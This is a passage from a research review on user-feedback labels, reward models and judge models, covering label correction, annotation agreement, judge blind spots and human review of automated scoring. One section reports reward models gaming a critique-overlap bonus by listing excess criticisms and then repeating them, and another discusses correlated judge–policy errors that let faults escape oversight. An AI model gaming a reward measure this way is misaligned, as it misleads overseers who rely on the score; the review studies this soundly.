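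Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that included a model. This is less favourable to corrections than the results of Gligorić and colleagues, whose method should never do worse than human labels alone. But that guarantee is for large samples, and it concerns the accuracy of an estimate, not whether a result crosses a significance threshold. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports another unfavourable case, a misinformation dataset on which design-based supervised learning did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, for reasons the researchers could not find.

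All these methods also treat the human labels as correct, so if the checkers share a misreading, for example because none of them speak the writer's dialect, the corrected results will contain it too.

### Why the individual labels stay wrong

A corrected average can show that hedging users are as dissatisfied as blunt ones, but a reward model learns from individual labels. Among 20,000 comments from the hedging group, the parser misses about 1,200 complaints and wrongly flags about 800 other comments as complaints. Checking 400 comments fixes about 40 of those errors and leaves 1,960. Egami and colleagues note that their method doesn't suit projects that need a label for each document. It can assign individual comments values such as 50 and −49, which only make sense as part of a sum.

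Developers could use the checked subset to replace the labels 1 and 0 with probabilities. In the hedging group, 78% of flagged comments and 7% of unflagged ones are complaints. In the blunt group, the figures are 82% and 3%. Training on these probabilities gives both groups the same average dissatisfaction. However, a hedged complaint that the parser missed still gets the same 7% as a thank-you.

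In the example of long and short answers, softening the labels also doesn't stop the policy from drifting towards short answers, because the estimated share of dissatisfied users is still about 22% for long answers and 18% for short ones. Correcting for the group isn't enough when the error depends on the combination of group and kind of answer. Developers would need checked comments for every such combination, and would have to know which combinations to look for.

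Saving the parser's probabilities helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's full set of probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can materially affect how efficiently human labels correct an estimate. For example, if a parser gives a hedged complaint a 40% chance of being negative, saving only the label "not a complaint" discards that probability.

Corrections can also go out of date. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method may mislead if the texts change over time. A policy's answers change during training, so users write different comments. Developers who correct the first round of feedback will therefore need new human labels for later rounds.

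### Errors that do no harm in training

A wrong reward doesn't always make the policy worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse what happens when a policy learns by making high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest version of their theory, every possible output $y$ has a score that determines its probability $\pi(y)$. During training, this score changes at the rate

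$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Common outputs therefore move faster than rare ones.

This can trap a policy on mediocre outputs. In one of the paper's simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards the best output is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as strong. The policy soon gives the mediocre output almost every time, so it has little chance of producing the best one and learning from its higher reward. If the mediocre output wrongly gets −1, training no longer pushes the policy towards it, and the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and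 colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

In the fever medicine example, a mediocre answer might be "Follow the instructions on the packet", and the best might give the right dose for the child's weight. If a nurse writes "Fine, I suppose" about the mediocre answer and the parser records a complaint, the policy may learn sooner to give the right dose. But if the policy hardly ever produces the right dose, the same error penalises the safest answer it is likely to give.

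Other errors make almost no difference. A wrong reward below the policy's starting average usually does no harm, because training would have steered the policy away from that output anyway. The exception is when the output is actually the best one. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect. Harmful errors include a high reward for a bad output and a middling reward for a bad output that the policy often produces, because the policy can get stuck producing it.

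The complaints about correct refusals that damaged WildReward fall under the exception, because they led to a low reward for the best available answer. The theory also doesn't show that the error in the two-group example is harmless, since long and short answers are both common and short ones get an undeserved advantage.

The proofs assume a very simple policy, a single prompt and exact calculations, but the researchers also ran experiments with real language models. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

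Developers can't yet reliably predict which errors are harmless. Shang and colleagues designed a measure of reward model accuracy that ignores errors their theory considers benign, then used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models. The new measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers therefore have no good reason to leave a known misreading in place in the hope that it helps.

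### Comments that people also read differently

Some apparent misreadings may not be mistakes. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. One task, for example, was to decide whether a text was about fiscal policy. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same instructions.

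The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers. In the seven studies where people agreed most, alpha was 0.61 among the people and, excluding the oldest model, between 0.47 and 0.64 when each model was compared with them. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among the people and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the models.

Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. To test this, the researchers set one person's labels aside and called a text clear if the other two people agreed on it and ambiguous if they disagreed. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models matched the third person on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts the people disagreed on.

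Better instructions resolved some of the disagreement. For one task, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, which raised alpha among the people from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached similar levels of agreement with the people, though two of the small models did worse with the longer instructions. A rule for comments that mix praise with criticism, like the nurse's, could help a feedback parser in the same way.

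The people had no training or practice for these tasks, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. A larger limitation is that similar agreement rates don't show that the models' errors are unrelated to which group wrote the comment. In the two-group example, the parser agrees with the correct labels on 94% of one group's comments and 90% of the other's, and both rates would look excellent in a study of agreement.

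Ambiguity also can't easily explain the wrong conclusions that Baumann and colleagues found, because they removed texts on which annotators disagreed. More than a third of their tasks had only one human label per text, so some ambiguous texts probably remained. But they found no significant relationship between how much annotators agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. The two studies are compatible if ambiguity causes much of the disagreement over individual texts, while fewer but one-sided errors distort comparisons between groups.

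Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by ambiguity in the task from a model's own mistakes on ordered scales. They have two more people label a small sample, then compare those people's error rate, $e_h$, with the model's, $e_m$. They attribute a share $e_h/(e_h + e_m)$ of the model's errors to ambiguity. They calculate this share separately for errors of one level, which may be a matter of judgement, and for larger errors, which suggest a misunderstanding. If people are one level off on 15% of comments and the model on 20%, the method attributes 8.6 of the model's 20 percentage points to ambiguity.

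This formula is only a rough guide. If people and the model have equal error rates, it attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task, whether the two misread the same comments or completely different ones. Small errors can also matter more than their size suggests if they are always in the same direction for one group.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts have no clear label. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper end counts every one as a yes. Suppose readers agree that 18% of the blunt group's comments are complaints and can't classify another 4%, while the figures for the hedging group are 14% and 12%. The ranges are 18% to 22% and 14% to 26%, so nobody can tell which group is more dissatisfied. Dropping the ambiguous comments would give 19% and 16%, a gap created by one group hedging more.

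Feedback has an advantage over political texts because the writer is often still available to explain it. Developers could ask a random sample of users from each group what they meant, to find out whether the parser is biased in one direction even on comments whose meaning other people can't determine.

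## Whether a model can check how feedback was used

Asking users what they meant can show whether a parser interpreted their comments correctly, but not whether those comments improved the model. Developers usually check this with a judge model, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Two research groups disagree about whether feedback from chats is useful, and much of the dispute depends on whether the judge can recognise an answer that a user's comment has improved.

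### Better on one test, worse on another

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi collected complaints about older chatbots' answers and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of replacement answers. They gave it the complaint and the rejected answer for the first set, but only the original request for the second. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements from one set or the other. If the complaints contained useful information, the first set should have produced better models.

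The table shows the results for conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly simple questions that people wrote by hand, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both using the same instructions.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
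| Replacements written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replacements written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the gain on MT-Bench shrank to 0.15 for Vicuna and disappeared for Mistral, but the losses on WildBench remained. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model follow such requests less closely. Their data was also noisy because their method for finding feedback often flagged messages that contained none.

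They also had a reward model compare the two kinds of replacement directly, using the LMSYS conversations. It preferred the complaint-based replacement 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time, or roughly even, when it was also given the complaint.

### Planted faults

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback improves answers but judge models fail to detect the improvement. To test this on answers with known faults, they took 500 difficult requests, such as programming and maths problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four ways: swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, and reversing a piece of logic. It also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix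 each fault.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the revisions in two ways. In the repair test, it saw the complaint and judged whether a revision had dealt with it. In the comparison, it picked the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The researchers repeated the process with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

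| Complaints and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge picked the fixed answer when only the complaint had led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 pairs |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 pairs |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 pairs |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 pairs |

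For Qwen3-8B and planted faults, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, while its text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is large with either set of figures.

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in a planted fault, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. It had trouble only when it compared two revisions, which also differed in wording and layout. According to a model that classified the changes, complaints led to more corrections of content and fewer changes of style. The researchers also put some unrepaired revisions through a second round. In 123 cases, a second round with the complaint fixed the fault and one without it did not. The judge picked the fixed answer in only 34% of these cases, apparently because it gave more weight to polish than to the repair.

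Part of the benefit came from telling the model to look again. For Qwen3-8B, a bare "Wrong" or "Nope" raised the repair rate by 10 points, compared with 17 for a complaint that only identified the problem and 32 for one that explained the fix.

### Does the reply hold for real complaints?

The evidence from planted faults is fairly strong, because the researchers knew what was broken and people agreed with the repair test (kappa = 0.81). Agreement was much lower on revisions made after real complaints (kappa = 0.24). The repair rates for real complaints in the table average about 60%. If the revisions that people checked had a similar rate, and people passed as many as the test did, a kappa of 0.24 means that people and the test agreed on about 64% of revisions, compared with 52% by chance.

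The kappa of 0.24 may be low simply because the task is hard. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that comparing a judge with people can mislead unless researchers also measure how well people agree with one another under matched conditions, and there is no such measurement for this kappa.

Obeying a complaint doesn't always improve an answer. If a parent wrongly insists that a correct dose should be doubled, a revision that doubles it passes the repair test, and one that keeps it fails. The judge is then expected to prefer the doubled dose, and is marked wrong if it picks the safe answer. Some of the judge's apparent failures may therefore have been good decisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the test only approximates real complaints.

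The judge's choices are another reason for caution. With Gemini 3 Flash and planted faults, it picked the complaint-based revision in 27% of all pairs and in 55% of those where only the complaint had led to a repair. With real complaints, the rate barely rose, from 32.5% to 34%. Either the judge could hardly detect these repairs, or the test was poor at identifying them. For Qwen3-8B's revisions after real complaints, the rate rose from 35% to 54%, so the test was of some use.

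The researchers had also filtered the real complaints, because some feedback applies only to the person who gave it. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later say that it should be vegan. The researchers kept only the 47.9% of feedback that Gemini 3 Flash classified as improving the answer for anyone asking the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of 165 sampled classifications.

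Liu, Zhang and Choi did not filter out personal complaints. If about half of the complaints were personal, their models learned to give everyone what one user wanted, such as the vegan recipe. This could explain the losses on WildBench even if the judge scored accurately. It is harder to explain the losses by errors in judging, because the same judge, GPT-4, gave the complaint-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench. GPT-4 would have to miss improvements mainly on harder questions, which is possible but untested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised existing answers and trained no models, so their results can't show that the models in the earlier study were better than their scores.

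### Blind spots that judge and policy share

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that a model that can't find a fault unaided will also struggle to recognise when that fault has been fixed. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision prompted by the complaint had fixed the fault. Gemini picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty, since a fault that is hard for Gemini may be hard for any judge.

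A much stronger judge helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the repaired answer in 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's pairs, while Qwen3-8B picked it in 67.6% when judging its own revisions. In a smaller test with GPT-OSS-20B as the revising model, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2% of the time. But developers training the strongest models don't have a much stronger model to use as a judge.

An equally strong judge may also share the model's weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and more overlap between models from the same developer. This matters here because Gemini models planted the faults, wrote the simulated complaints, made the better revisions and judged the results.

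Even a modest correlation between a policy's mistakes and a judge's makes the judge miss many more of the faults that the policy leaves in its answers. Suppose each misses 20% of all faults. If their mistakes are independent, the judge misses 20% of the faults that the policy leaves. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, both miss 8% of all faults, so the judge misses 40% of those that the policy leaves.

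*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured about the same correlation between models checking the same claims. When a claim was false, both models in a pair accepted it 13.3% of the time. Probes, which use a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict, reduced this to 9.1% because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

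Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of judge tended to be wrong in the same cases, even with the vendors' more advanced models. A user who knows the right dose can supply information that all of these judges lack, but a judge that doesn't see the user's comment may give no credit for using it.

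### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A judge that misses the important fault can still pick the better answer, as with the flawed critiques that Wang and colleagues found behind many correct choices in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Training that rewards only correct choices rewards those critiques too, so the researchers add a bonus when a reward model's critique makes the same main points as a human's:

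$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and } S \le 0.5 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. GPT-5-mini extracts the core points from each critique and calculates $S$, an F1 score for the overlap between the two. A wrong choice earns no bonus, because the researchers found that wrong choices almost never came with a sound critique.

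They tested this check on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as sound or flawed. The table shows how often three language models gave the same label, first when asked directly and then after comparing the critique's core points with those of a human critique.

| Checking model | Asked directly | Compared with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
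| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

Although the sample is small, all three models were much better at checking a critique when they had a person's comment to compare it with.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons had human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. They had to keep retraining it because its accuracy fell as the reward model's critiques changed.

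With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better on all seven tests than one trained on the same data without it. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.4%, calculated from the individual scores. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match them.)

The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy. The policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52.3% of comparisons, and the other policy won 39.4%. But four judge models made these comparisons, so the result depends on model judgement, which is what is in dispute. A better test used programming problems with automated checks. When the reward models chose the best of eight programs, the one trained with critiques picked a correct program 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the one trained without them. On maths problems, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points.

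### What overlap with a human critique can miss

Suppose a nurse rejects an answer because it gives the wrong dose and doesn't ask the child's weight. If the reward model's critique includes only the dose error, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so $S$ is 0.67 and the model gets the bonus. If the critique also includes two real faults that the nurse didn't mention, its precision drops to one third, $S$ drops to 0.4, and the model gets no bonus. If the nurse instead overlooks the wrong dose and rejects the answer for its tone, a critique that includes only the dose error also gets no bonus.

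Reward models also learned to exploit the measure. When the researchers used recall alone, the model wrote far too many criticisms, which made it more likely that some would match. F1 discouraged this, but after longer training the model began repeating the same criticism, and the researchers had to tell GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, in which each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason. Even the best of 19 language models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. It is hard to judge whether this is low without knowing how many of one person's reasons a second person would give.

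Training has a clearer effect on the reasons a model gives. Rewarding one model only for correct choices lowered the match between its reasons and human reasons from 25% to 21%, and raised the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the match to 37%. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover, the match rose only from 24% to 25%.

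In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence that a reward model's reasons affect the policy trained with it. They trained the same policy with two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than a point on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving, while the other got much worse even though its rewards kept rising. On HelpSteer3, the reward model used to train the worse policy gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other.

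Across a few reward models, the share of cases where the model made the right choice and gave sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the resulting policy, compared with 0.37 for the share of right choices alone. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so soundness partly meant agreement with Gemini. Lai and colleagues accept that several valid lines of reasoning can support the same choice. They think this matters little in practice because other advanced models usually agreed with the references, though those models could be making the same mistakes as Gemini.

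A convincing critique doesn't show that the choice it supports is correct. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when model judges disagreed with people, the judges' written reasons still supported their own verdicts in about two thirds of cases.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Neither study of user feedback combined training with a reliable check on real complaints. An experiment to settle the question could start with a few hundred complaints about code, calculations or medicine doses. Automated tests or reference tables can show whether the user was right and which revision fixed the fault, so people wouldn't have to compare long answers, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found prohibitively difficult. The sample needn't be huge, because their figure of 34% has a standard error of only about 3 points. The main uncertainty in that figure is whether the labels were correct.

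A judge model would compare the two revisions of each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. If it still chose unrepaired answers when it couldn't see the complaint, that would confirm that the blind spot occurs with real feedback. If it chose correctly once it saw the complaint, developers could fix much of the problem by showing the complaint to the judge.

The next step would be to train four copies of the same model on equal amounts of data. Two would train on answers written with the complaint and two on answers written without it. Within each pair, one would train on all the conversations and the other only on those where the complaint applied to everyone. A fifth copy could train on answers written after only the message "Something is wrong", to separate the effect of what users said from the benefit of a second attempt.

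All five would then answer new questions, including long and detailed ones like those in WildBench. Automated tests would score the answers where possible, and experts would rate the rest without knowing which model wrote each one. The choice of raters matters. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers'. The experts would also have to rate model-written answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, a judge model met the standard for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models.

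If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the complaint-trained models will do better on the automated tests and with the experts, but a judge model will not detect the improvement. If the feedback is mostly noise, they will do no better on any measure. If personal wishes caused the losses on WildBench, only the complaint-trained model that learned from unfiltered conversations will do worse there.

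## How people can oversee automated scoring

Experts could rate every answer in an experiment with a few hundred complaints, but they can't do that for a whole training set. At 30 seconds per label, one person would need about 1,550 hours to check WildReward's 186,000 labels. Developers have to choose which comments reviewers check, and that choice determines which errors the reviewers can find.

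### Letting the rater confirm the meaning

The rater knows best what a comment meant, so a system could show raters its interpretation and ask whether it is right. But people can't easily check a structured value by looking at it. A nurse who sees "opening +0.5, dose −1" might agree without knowing what a training program will do with those numbers.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with database queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Their system, APEL, starts with a request in English, such as for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A language model then writes several candidate programs. One of them returns every first name that appears in both a list of cat owners and a list of dog owners, so it can wrongly return a name shared by one student who has only a cat and another who has only a dog. This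 mistake is hard to see in the code, even for an expert.

APEL therefore shows people what the programs do. It invents a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, runs the candidates on it, and asks which result is correct. Someone who has never written a program can see that no Alice owns both and will choose a result without that name. If $s$ is a candidate program, $i$ the invented database and $r$ the person's choice, APEL updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule:

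$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(s)\; p(r \mid s(i))$$

Here $p(s)$ is the candidate's probability before the question, and $s(i)$ is the result it returns. The last term allows for human error. At first, the researchers assumed that people choose correctly 70% of the time and otherwise guess, so one wrong choice lowers the right program's probability without eliminating it. APEL searches for the database of at most 30 records whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is right. In the trial, the databases averaged about 8 records.

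Eleven university students with no experience of the query language worked on 240 requests, with an average of 2.5 students per request. The table shows how often each method produced the right program, as a percentage.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's first choice | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Students using APEL | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
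| Original expert annotators | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Right program among the candidates | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The students' individual choices were right only 72% of the time, but combining several of them with the language model's probabilities raised accuracy from 59% to 75%, the same as the experts'.

The tie with the experts is a less firm result than the improvement over the language model, because two of the researchers used APEL themselves to set the correct answers. They replaced 61 of the 240 expert programs, which is why the experts score 75%. The dataset's corresponding author agreed with the corrections, but answers set with APEL may be more likely to correct the kinds of error that APEL exposes well.

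For feedback, a system could show the consequences of each reading in a similar way. Suppose a parser can't tell whether the nurse is complaining about the dose or the opening. BabbleLabble's filters would miss a swap of the two, but the nurse would not. The system could offer two revisions of the answer, one that changes only the dose and one that changes only the opening, and ask which fixes the problem. Say the parser gives the wrong reading a 60% chance, and nurses choose correctly 70% of the time and otherwise guess between the two. They then pick the right revision 85% of the time. If the nurse picks the new dose, the probability of the correct reading rises from 40% to

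$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.85}{0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.15} = 79\%$$

A second choice that agrees with the first would raise it to 96%.

This only works if the right reading is among the candidates, and in the APEL trial it was missing for 12% of requests. Some of the students also found the work so boring that they wouldn't do it again, even though they earned at least $15 for every 30 requests. Others lost time guessing what a vague request meant. Developers could routinely ask hired raters such questions, but they could probably ask chatbot users about only a small share of their comments.

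Confirmation also reveals only what the rater meant, so a parent who wrongly wants a correct dose doubled will confirm that reading.

### What a random sample can miss

Reading a random sample of labels works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of the wrong ones is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals, or 0.31% of WildReward's data. A random sample of 100 labels would miss all of them about 73% of the time. Developers would need to read about 970 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because one odd label looks like an accident, they would need to read about 2,050 for the same chance of seeing at least three.

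If a reader finds no errors in 100 random labels, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 5,500 labels in a dataset of this size. Peng and colleagues found little noise in their sample of 100. When two of them checked about 1,000 labels for a separate test set, they removed roughly 50 because at least one of them thought the user's complaint reflected personal taste rather than a poor answer.

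Sampling by category can find rare errors with much less reading, provided the categories separate the errors from everything else. All the faulty refusal labels were negative, but about 131,000 labels were negative in total, so sampling only from these would reduce the number a reviewer needs to read only from 970 to about 680. A narrower category would help far more. If 2,000 of the negative labels concerned refusals (an invented figure), 29% of them would be wrong, and a reviewer who read just 10 would find at least one error 97% of the time.

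A keyword search or a language model can sort answers into categories such as refusals, code and medical advice with little effort. A reviewer who checks 30 labels from each of 30 categories reads 900 labels, fewer than they would have to read in the random sample to find one faulty refusal. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, developers have to weight each category by its size. They also have to think of the right categories, and someone who has never considered complaints about refusals has no reason to sample them separately.

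Reading messages without a specific error in mind can reveal what to check for. Peng and colleagues discovered the faulty refusal labels while reading 200 messages that gpt-oss-120b had classified, before they built the full dataset. Even if all 200 had come from the finished dataset, the chance of including at least one faulty refusal label would have been only about 46%. They may have been lucky, or there may be more such errors than 572, a figure that comes from a language model's check rather than a human count.

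People noticed a type of error, and a model then searched the whole dataset for more examples, which is a good division of labour. This depended on the readers being able to see both the request and the answer. Someone who saw only the message "You didn't answer my question" and the label "negative" would have approved the label.

### Sending doubtful comments to people

Reviewers can find more errors per hour if the system sends them the comments it labels with the least confidence. The simplest version is abstention, in which the parser leaves unclear comments unlabeled. People could also read some of the messages that WildReward dropped as neutral, to recover feedback from users who hedge.

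A developer can set a confidence threshold, which is how sure the system must be to act without human review. Peng and colleagues tried this on their reward model, using the gap between two answers' scores as a measure of confidence. When they kept only pairs with a gap of at least 0.2, about half the pairs remained, and accuracy rose from about 78% on all pairs to 87% on those. The reward model was therefore right on roughly 70% of the pairs below the threshold. If people had judged all of those pairs correctly, they would have removed about 70% of the errors, leaving the 30% that were in the unchecked half.

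A shopping company reports catching a similar share of mistakes with less human review. In *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel*, Shivaram and Kale (2026) describe a judge model that splits a shopper's request into requirements such as "waterproof" and "under $150", checks a product against each one, and passes uncertain cases to people. They say that it catches up to 69% of the AI's mistakes while people review 25% of cases. Reviewing a random quarter of cases would catch about 25%. The 69% figure is the company's own and an upper limit, so at least 31% of mistakes remain in the cases that nobody reads.

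Disagreement between models is another sign that a label is uncertain. Nakamura and colleagues found that models tend to disagree on the same texts as people, and they propose using model disagreement to direct human review. Researchers would first apply their instructions by hand to a small random sample and clarify any rules that cause trouble. Several models would then label more texts, and people would review the ones the models disagree on before any model labels the full collection. This review improves the instructions as well as the individual labels, so it can prevent many later errors.

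All these methods miss errors that the models make confidently and have in common. For example, any good parser will confidently label "You didn't answer my question" as negative, and a second parser will give it the same label, whether or not the AI was right to refuse. The methods will also miss the error if several models have learned to classify jokes in a particular dialect as angry.

Shared errors can make the system look more accurate. Suppose two parsers label each comment as a complaint or not, and each mislabels 10% of them. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of comments, and reviewing those exposes 90% of the first parser's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 9% of comments, so reviewers have half as much to read but find only 45% of the first parser's mistakes. A fall in disagreement might therefore mean that the parsers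 have improved or that they have become more alike. Reviewers can tell which only by checking a sample of the comments on which the parsers confidently agree.

### When a model may replace a rater

People overseeing automated scoring also have to decide whether to use a model at all, and checks on individual labels don't settle that. An F1 score of 0.6 might be poor on an easy task but as good as any person's on a hard one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that compares the model with people who do the same work and gives a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples.

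The test leaves out one person at a time and treats the others as the standard. For each example, it compares how closely the model and the excluded person match the remaining people. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats person $j$ if a statistical test supports

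$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ favors the model because its labels are cheaper. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it beats at least half the people, though Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

In a hypothetical example, three nurses and a model each decide whether the same 100 comments are complaints. Compared with the first nurse, the model does at least as well on 88 comments, and the nurse does at least as well on 90. With a margin of 0.15, the model needs to exceed 0.75 (0.90 minus 0.15). Its 0.88 does so by more than chance would explain, so it wins this comparison. If it also wins against the second nurse but loses to the third, it has won two comparisons out of three and may replace a rater.

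On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. A newer version of the test gives less favourable results, even though the models tested are more recent. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note that the original requires the same people to label every example, which rarely happens when a large pool of raters contributes a few judgements each. Their version needs only three or more human labels per example, from anyone. It repeatedly replaces one of those labels with the model's and checks whether agreement, usually measured by Krippendorff's alpha, falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 among three people, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may drop to 0.56 when the model's labels replace some of theirs.

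Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each, they passed in 47%. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on film reviews may fail on medical feedback. About 100 examples were often enough to decide whether a model passed.

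A feedback parser that passes the test interprets comments much as other readers do, but the writer may have meant something else. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while misrepresenting a smaller group, because the human labels come from the whole pool. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires a record of who belongs to each group and enough labels from each one.

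### Two judges in daily use

Two companies described in 2026 how people supervise their judge models. Their descriptions show how a small team can oversee far more scores than it could read. Both systems score what an AI has written, not comments from raters, so neither shows how well a parser interprets feedback.

Netflix used language models to write one-sentence explanations of its recommendations, for instance that a film resembles one the viewer has watched. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. A judge model checked each one against three required criteria. If an explanation failed, the system sent the judge's reason back to the writing model, which had up to three more attempts before the explanation was discarded.

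Each week, people re-rated about 300 explanations. The sample covered those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the system discarded, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label served as the truth. Kong and colleagues then compared the judge with the individual raters, using measures such as the share of bad explanations it caught. They raised an alert if the judge's score on any measure $M$ fell below

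$$\text{mean}(M_{\text{raters}}) - 2\,\text{sd}(M_{\text{raters}})$$

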